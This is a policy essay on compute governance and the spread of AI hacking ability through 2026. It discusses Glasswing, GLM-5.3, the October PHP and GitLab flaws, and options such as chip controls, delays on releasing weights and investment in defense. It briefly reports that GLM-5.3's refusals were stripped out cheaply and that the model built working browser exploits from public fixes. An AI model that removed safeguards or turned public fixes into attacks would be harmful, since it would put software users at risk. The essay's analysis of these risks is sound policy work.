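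| Where the provider observes | What it knows | What it usually doesn't know | Harms that pass through it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large training run | customer, chips, dates, location | training data, purpose, resulting abilities | new frontier capabilities, including those needed for automated AI research or novel weapons |
| Chips rented to run a downloaded model | account holder, payment, number of chips, hours | which model is running, requests and answers | hacking of weakly defended networks, misuse of biological tools, mass analysis of intercepted messages |
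| Model sold as a service | account holder, requests and answers, history of use | real identity in some cases, what happens afterwards | hacking and biological assistance, distillation |

The rules in force in 2026 mainly cover the first row. EU and California laws cover developers of large models, and the November rule covers large supplies of chips to companies headquartered in certain countries. In the second row, the November rule applies only to those companies, and only if they have hundreds of chips. The January rule also covers small customers, but only for chips sold to China or Macau under its terms. In the third row, providers mostly decide for themselves what to watch for, although the EU law requires developers of the largest models to reduce serious risks, and both laws require them to report incidents.

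### Large users and small misuses

Compute governance might still work if dangerous projects increasingly need a lot of inference. Reasoning models and agents use far more tokens than simple chatbots, and often get better results when allowed to use more. OpenAI's median researcher uses $2,400 worth of AI a day. A developer trying to automate its research, or a state trying to read everyone's messages, would need thousands of chips for as long as the project lasted. Even with a downloaded model, they would have to rent a large amount of computing power or own a large cluster.

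The argument holds for harms that depend on scale. An agency reading a billion messages a day with Kimi K3.1 Pro would need about 32 times the capacity in the November rule. Such a user stands out in a cloud company's accounts for as long as the work continues, while a single training run may be over in three months.

It fails for harms that a single success can cause. Even at 10% of peak speed, a cluster of 760 H100s could do the computing for a full-length attempt to hack one of the UK's simulated networks in about nine minutes. It could do the computing for the heaviest user in the novice biology trial in about four seconds. A thousand of these hacking attempts a month would need only about a fifth of the threshold.

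Lowering the threshold would not solve this. At the end of 2025 the world had roughly 20 million H100-equivalents of AI compute, so at most about 26,000 customers could have held 760 of them at once. With a threshold of eight, the size of one server, the maximum would be 2.5 million. The real numbers would be smaller because a few companies hold most of the chips, but officials would still have to examine a great many universities, hospitals and small businesses to find a few criminals. A small user's chip count would also give them almost no evidence of the user's purpose.

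Identity checks scale better than reviews because a company can verify a customer's name without studying the customer's work. Checking accounts of every size, as in the 2024 proposal, would make attacks easier to trace afterwards and might discourage some attackers, but it would rarely stop the first attack. A provider that sees requests and answers has a better chance of stopping it, but only while the misuse runs through its service.

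A fixed amount of compute also produces a more capable model every year. If the compute needed for a given result falls tenfold in a year, then by late 2027 a 90-day run on 760 H100s will achieve what takes 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP today, which is more than the estimate for Kimi K3's pretraining. A government could respond by regularly lowering its thresholds, but this would bring in more ordinary users each time. It could also attach duties to what a model can do, as the EU partly does when it designates models below 10²⁵ FLOP. Testing ability is slower and more open to dispute than counting chips, but it would not miss a dangerous model just because its developer used little compute.

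## What is a lead of a few months worth?

When a closed model gains a dangerous ability, defenders learn roughly what attackers will be able to do once downloadable models catch up. AISI treats the time in between as a preparation window, when defenders with access to the best closed models can act before others get the same ability without the safeguards. The window closes permanently, because a developer that has published a model's weights can't monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model.

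In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner calls much the same interval an "adaptation buffer". Her idea is broader because much of the preparation doesn't involve AI, such as teaching the operators of critical infrastructure what to expect, planning how the economy would recover from a major attack, and screening orders for synthetic DNA. Governments can lengthen the buffer by delaying the spread of an ability or forecasting it sooner.

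The value of the lead depends on how long the defense takes. Six months is plenty of time to update a browser, but very little to build the capacity to scale up vaccine production, which Toner also suggests.

### From April to the autumn of 2026

Hacking is the only dangerous ability for which a whole window has opened and closed so far. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and gave it only to selected defenders through Project Glasswing. Zhipu AI published the weights of GLM-5.3 in August, four to five months later. *GLM-5.3*, an October article by the hosting company Donweb, reports that in Anthropic's comparison of the two models on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. For attacks on whole networks, the window lasted until Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, almost seven months after Anthropic's announcement.

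Many defenders had less time than that. Todd reported on October 7, in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*, that Anthropic had merged Glasswing with another access program and created three tiers so that more defenders could take part. By then, GLM-5.3 had been available for anyone to download for more than a month.

A duty to report training runs could have given officials earlier notice. If Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February, as Cloutier and colleagues consider possible, a report at that point would have given them about seven extra weeks. But someone would still have had to test the model to find out that it was unusually good at building exploits.

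### What defenders did with the time

Fasano and colleagues describe Glasswing as a head start in which trusted defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Anthropic also searches open-source software itself, reports flaws to the maintainers, and keeps a public ledger of the results. The security firm VulnCheck has followed that ledger closely. The table compares the counts in Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) with those in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). The November figure for reports without a recorded fix comes from Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026).

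| | Early September 2026 | Early November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All findings | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Findings on the public ledger | 2,736 | 7,349 |
| Reported to maintainers, no fix recorded | 2,096 | 4,866 |
| Marked as fixed | 202 | 217 |
| Withdrawn | 245 | 419 |
| Marked as duplicates | 2 | 1,654 |

In two months Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings and recorded 15 fixes, or about one fix for every 790 new findings. The headline comparison, 217 fixes out of 37,966 findings, is a little unfair to maintainers, because most of those findings hadn't even reached the ledger. A better measure is the share of reported flaws with a recorded fix:

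217 ÷ (217 + 4,866) ≈ 4%

In September that share was about 9%, so maintainers were falling further behind. Some reports also wasted their time. The maintainers of the code library curl, for example, rejected 19 of 34 published reports.

The ledger covers only part of the defensive work, though. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that it leaves out whatever partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products. The ledger may also be out of date, since Anthropic published it on May 22 and didn't update it until around the start of September.

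Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October 2026, more than in any earlier full year, and credited language models for the volume, Krebs on Security reported in *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*. That is over six times as many fixes in one month as the Glasswing ledger recorded in seven months. The two counts cover different kinds of software and flaws, but much of the difference is surely because Microsoft pays people to write, test and ship fixes, while many open-source projects rely on a few volunteers.

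It is harder to tell whether all this prevented attacks. VulnCheck found 442 entries crediting Anthropic in the public catalog of software flaws, and knew of attackers exploiting only two of those flaws. Across all software, the share of recorded flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, according to VulnCheck figures that the French site Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*.

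A steady share still means more exploited flaws, because the number of recorded flaws had more than doubled, to over 100,000 by mid-November. If 1.4% is right for both years, attackers exploited about 1,400 of the flaws recorded in 2026 and fewer than 700 of those recorded in 2025. The share also doesn't measure how many victims each flaw had or how quickly the attacks came.

### The October vulnerabilities

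So many critical security flaws became public in October 2026 that people began to call the month "Black October". The best known were two in PHP, the programming language behind a large share of the world's websites. They let an attacker run their own code on a server, and PHP's security team rated them 9.2 out of 10 for severity.

Everyone involved in the disclosure had agreed to keep the flaws secret until October 22, but a forum post revealed their existence on October 20. PHP's maintainers then announced an emergency release for the next day, according to The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell* (2026). Silcock (2026) reports in *Is this the new cyber normal?* that the PHP Foundation blamed the security company Calif for leaking a video of the attack, and another company, Chainguard, for publishing fixes six hours too early. The Hacker News knew of no exploitation before the release, but Silcock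 writes that attackers were already exploiting the flaws by then.

More notice may not be what defenders mainly need. An audit found one of the two flaws in 2024, but the PHP Foundation set it aside because it had bigger concerns, its developers couldn't agree on a fix, and nobody could work out how to turn the flaw into a real attack. The developers' two years of warning didn't help until an AI model made the danger concrete. The people who run PHP servers then got less than a day's official notice of the fix.

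Even a prompt fix doesn't reach every machine. On October 20, about 884,000 of the roughly 1.5 million internet-facing machines that disclosed their PHP version were running version 8.1 or older, for which PHP no longer issues fixes. When The Hacker News published its report, nobody had confirmed that the flaws affected those versions. A longer window does little for machines running unsupported versions unless somebody replaces the software.

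GitLab, which many organizations use to store and manage their code, had similar trouble. *GitLab Vulnerability Exploited One Day After Disclosure* (Arghire, 2026) reports that attackers began exploiting a critical flaw in September, one day after it became public. Another flaw the next month had the maximum severity score of 10 and affected self-managed versions going back 12 years, according to *Critical GitLab Flaw (CVSS 10.0) Could Allow Unauthenticated RCE* (The Hacker News, 2026).

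*Attacker Tried to Exploit Alpine Linux’s GitLab via CVSS 10.0 Flaw* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that somebody then tried to use that flaw against Alpine Linux, a widely used operating system project. Its administrators rebuilt the server and discovered that upgrading GitLab had not been enough, because the flaw was in Ruby, a separate component that also needed an update. Problems like this are one reason a flaw can be recorded as fixed months before it is fixed on a real machine.

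### What part open-weight models played

Calif, working in an OpenAI program to secure open-source software, and Wiz, a security company owned by Google, separately used closed models to find the PHP flaws. They built the exploits with GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon. The most alarming event of the month therefore began with defensive research, followed by a failure to keep a secret.

There is no firm public evidence that attackers used open-weight models in October, and no good evidence that they didn't. In an October 6 post summarized in the Donweb article, Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open language models, argued that public information links most existing AI-assisted attacks to closed models. One would expect that whether or not attackers used open-weight models, because Anthropic and OpenAI can watch their customers and publish reports about the criminals among them, while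 an attacker with a private copy of GLM-5.3 leaves no record at any AI company.

Open-weight models can do some of this work. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes how GLM-5.3 built its Firefox attacks from published fixes. The model had up to 48 hours for each of the six versions, and every time it built a web page that could read a visitor's files. The fastest attempt took 12 hours.

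The attack cost $1,000 per version, but the researchers spent over $100,000 on Firefox in total, including preparation such as building a realistic test environment. The attacks on the newest versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla has since fixed. The researchers spent a similar amount on Chrome without success. Ament and colleagues do not say whether open-weight models help attackers more than defenders overall.

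Both browsers now ship updates every week, but that may still be too slow. If Mozilla publishes a fix the day after a release, users don't receive it for another six days, and GLM-5.3 needed at most two days. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship.

The preparation window let maintainers publish fixes at relatively low risk, because only a few trusted organizations had models that could turn a fix into an attack so cheaply. Now users have to install each fix before attackers exploit the flaw it reveals. The 4,866 reported flaws without a recorded fix are therefore a bigger problem than they look, because each eventual repair in public code will give attackers a clue that they can use within a day or two.

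### Lambert and the warnings

Lambert argued on October 6 that the disaster people had predicted for open-weight models had not come. GLM-5.3 had roughly the ability that made Mythos Preview frightening, its weights had been public for over a month, and little had visibly changed. He also claimed that if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos as an open-weight model in April, "the world would have been more or less fine". He expected more incidents, but as an acceleration of existing trends.

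In Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, written on October 30 after the PHP and GitLab disclosures, he quotes the warnings he had been answering:

- Rob Wiblin, a podcast host at 80,000 Hours, had said in April that if Mythos reached criminals or hostile states, "it would be an actual disaster".
- Anthropic had written that such abilities would soon spread and that the fallout "could be severe".
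- Mowshowitz had predicted that the model would give attackers previously unknown exploits for essentially all software, and that "It would be chaos". Lambert considers this one more reasonable, and notes that the chaos has so far stayed with companies that run large digital products.

Lambert still largely stands by his view, but he is "nervous about it". He now doubts that "fine" is the right word for an expensive, forced change in how the whole industry handles software. He also says he should have given more credit to people in AI safety who had reasonably discussed the problem as a period of instability. He mentions the theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance but doesn't rely on it, since the cryptocurrency industry has a long history of hacks.

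His October evidence is fair against anyone who predicted immediate collapse. It is much weaker evidence for his claim about April. By the time GLM-5.3 came out, Glasswing's partners had been searching their software for at least four months. An open-weight Mythos in April would have given them no head start at all. A quiet September could mean that the danger was exaggerated, or that the head start worked, and the public record can't separate the two. (The ledger's 217 fixes can't have made much difference to the whole internet, but the partners' unpublished repairs might have.)

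Six or seven weeks is also a short test. Finding an exploit is only one stage of an attack, and criminals also need time to build tools and choose victims. Lambert himself notes that, for the Firefox result, someone still has to get people to visit the page.

### What to do about the spread

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang want to keep AI that could cause a catastrophe away from malicious actors by tracking advanced chips, locking down model weights and building safeguards into models. Toner, responding to their proposal, thinks it mixes up two kinds of target. A frontier target covers whichever systems are largest at the time, so controls on big clusters can work. A policy with a fixed-capability target, such as stopping a novice from hacking a power grid, has to keep up with the falling cost of reaching that capability.

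She compares this to a world in which the amount of uranium needed for a bomb shrinks every year, until the authorities have to watch anyone with a large plot of land. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* argues that nuclear controls took decades of diplomacy, constant spending and even military confrontation, and that they were enforceable only because weapons depend on enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck.

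For hacking, Toner's argument looks even stronger now. She wrote that a capability often goes from needing a world-class cluster to needing only a gaming card in a couple of years, and it now takes closer to one. But she favors chip controls to limit how many players can train frontier models, and she expressly leaves the risk of AI takeover out of her argument.

*Limits on releasing weights.* Toner also supports modest delays before developers make new abilities public. Events in 2026 support her view, since four to seven months was enough for well-funded companies to do a great deal. Such delays would be hard to enforce because the best open-weight models come mostly from Chinese developers, so an American or British rule would bind the wrong companies. Asking developers to release weights with better safeguards isn't a full substitute for a delay, because others can remove them. According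 to the Donweb article, Anthropic's team stripped out most of GLM-5.3's refusals on its first try, using about $4,400 of chip time.

American lawmakers have focused on who uses Chinese models. On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on American companies that have adopted them, including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of Cursor (The Record, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*). The chairs call this adoption a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years. They want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models. These measures might protect companies from hidden faults or dependence on a rival state, but they would not stop criminals from downloading the same weights, and more American open models would give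 criminals more to download.

*Openness.* In *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake*, Lambert and Xu (2026) fear that Washington could ban open models by accident or on purpose. They argue that openness makes technology safer and drives economic growth. In a Harvard lecture, *Open Language Models* (2026), Lambert lists other reasons people give for openness, including scientific progress, individual freedom and the worry that a few companies will control the technology. AISI adds that users can run an open model privately, adapt it, and rely on it not to change, and that some safety research is impossible without the weights.

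A small software project with no invitation to Glasswing can also use GLM-5.3 to check its code for security flaws. Fasano and colleagues, who are very critical of the model's release, accept that its abilities can help defenders. It is unknown how much this offsets the help the model gives attackers. Finding more flaws doesn't help a project much if it lacks people to fix them.

*Investment in defense.* Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that controlling which systems exist and how they spread becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that such control blocks good uses along with harmful ones. They want governments to help society adapt as well. AISI's July study repeats the advice of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre to invest in baseline security and AI-assisted defense.

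The events of 2026 suggest that money should go to fixing flaws, since models already find more than anyone can handle. Public money helped pay for the 2024 PHP audit, which found a flaw that later caused widespread alarm, but nobody had the time and authority to repair it. Paying maintainers and replacing software that no longer gets updates would probably prevent more attacks than another large search.

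These policies ask very different things of compute visibility:

| Policy | Supporters | What officials would have to see |
|---|---|---|
| Keep dangerous abilities from malicious actors indefinitely | Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang | eventually, every server that can run such a model |
| Limit who can train frontier models | Toner, for frontier targets | large clusters, their owners and their users |
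| Delay the release of weights | Toner, for limited periods | developers close to a dangerous ability, including those who only improve an existing model |
| Keep Chinese models out of sensitive systems | the two House chairs | which software contractors use; compute is irrelevant |
| Protect open release | Lambert and Xu | nothing |
| Invest in defense | Bernardi and colleagues, Toner, AISI | large training runs, as early notice, followed by tests of the finished models |

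Investing in defense makes the best use of a government's incomplete view of training runs. Missing some runs shortens the warning time, but a policy of stopping the spread entirely fails as soon as the government misses one developer who publishes a model. Toner doesn't promise that preparation will be enough, though. There may be hardly any time to prepare if several new threats arrive within a few years, or if someone finds a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking.
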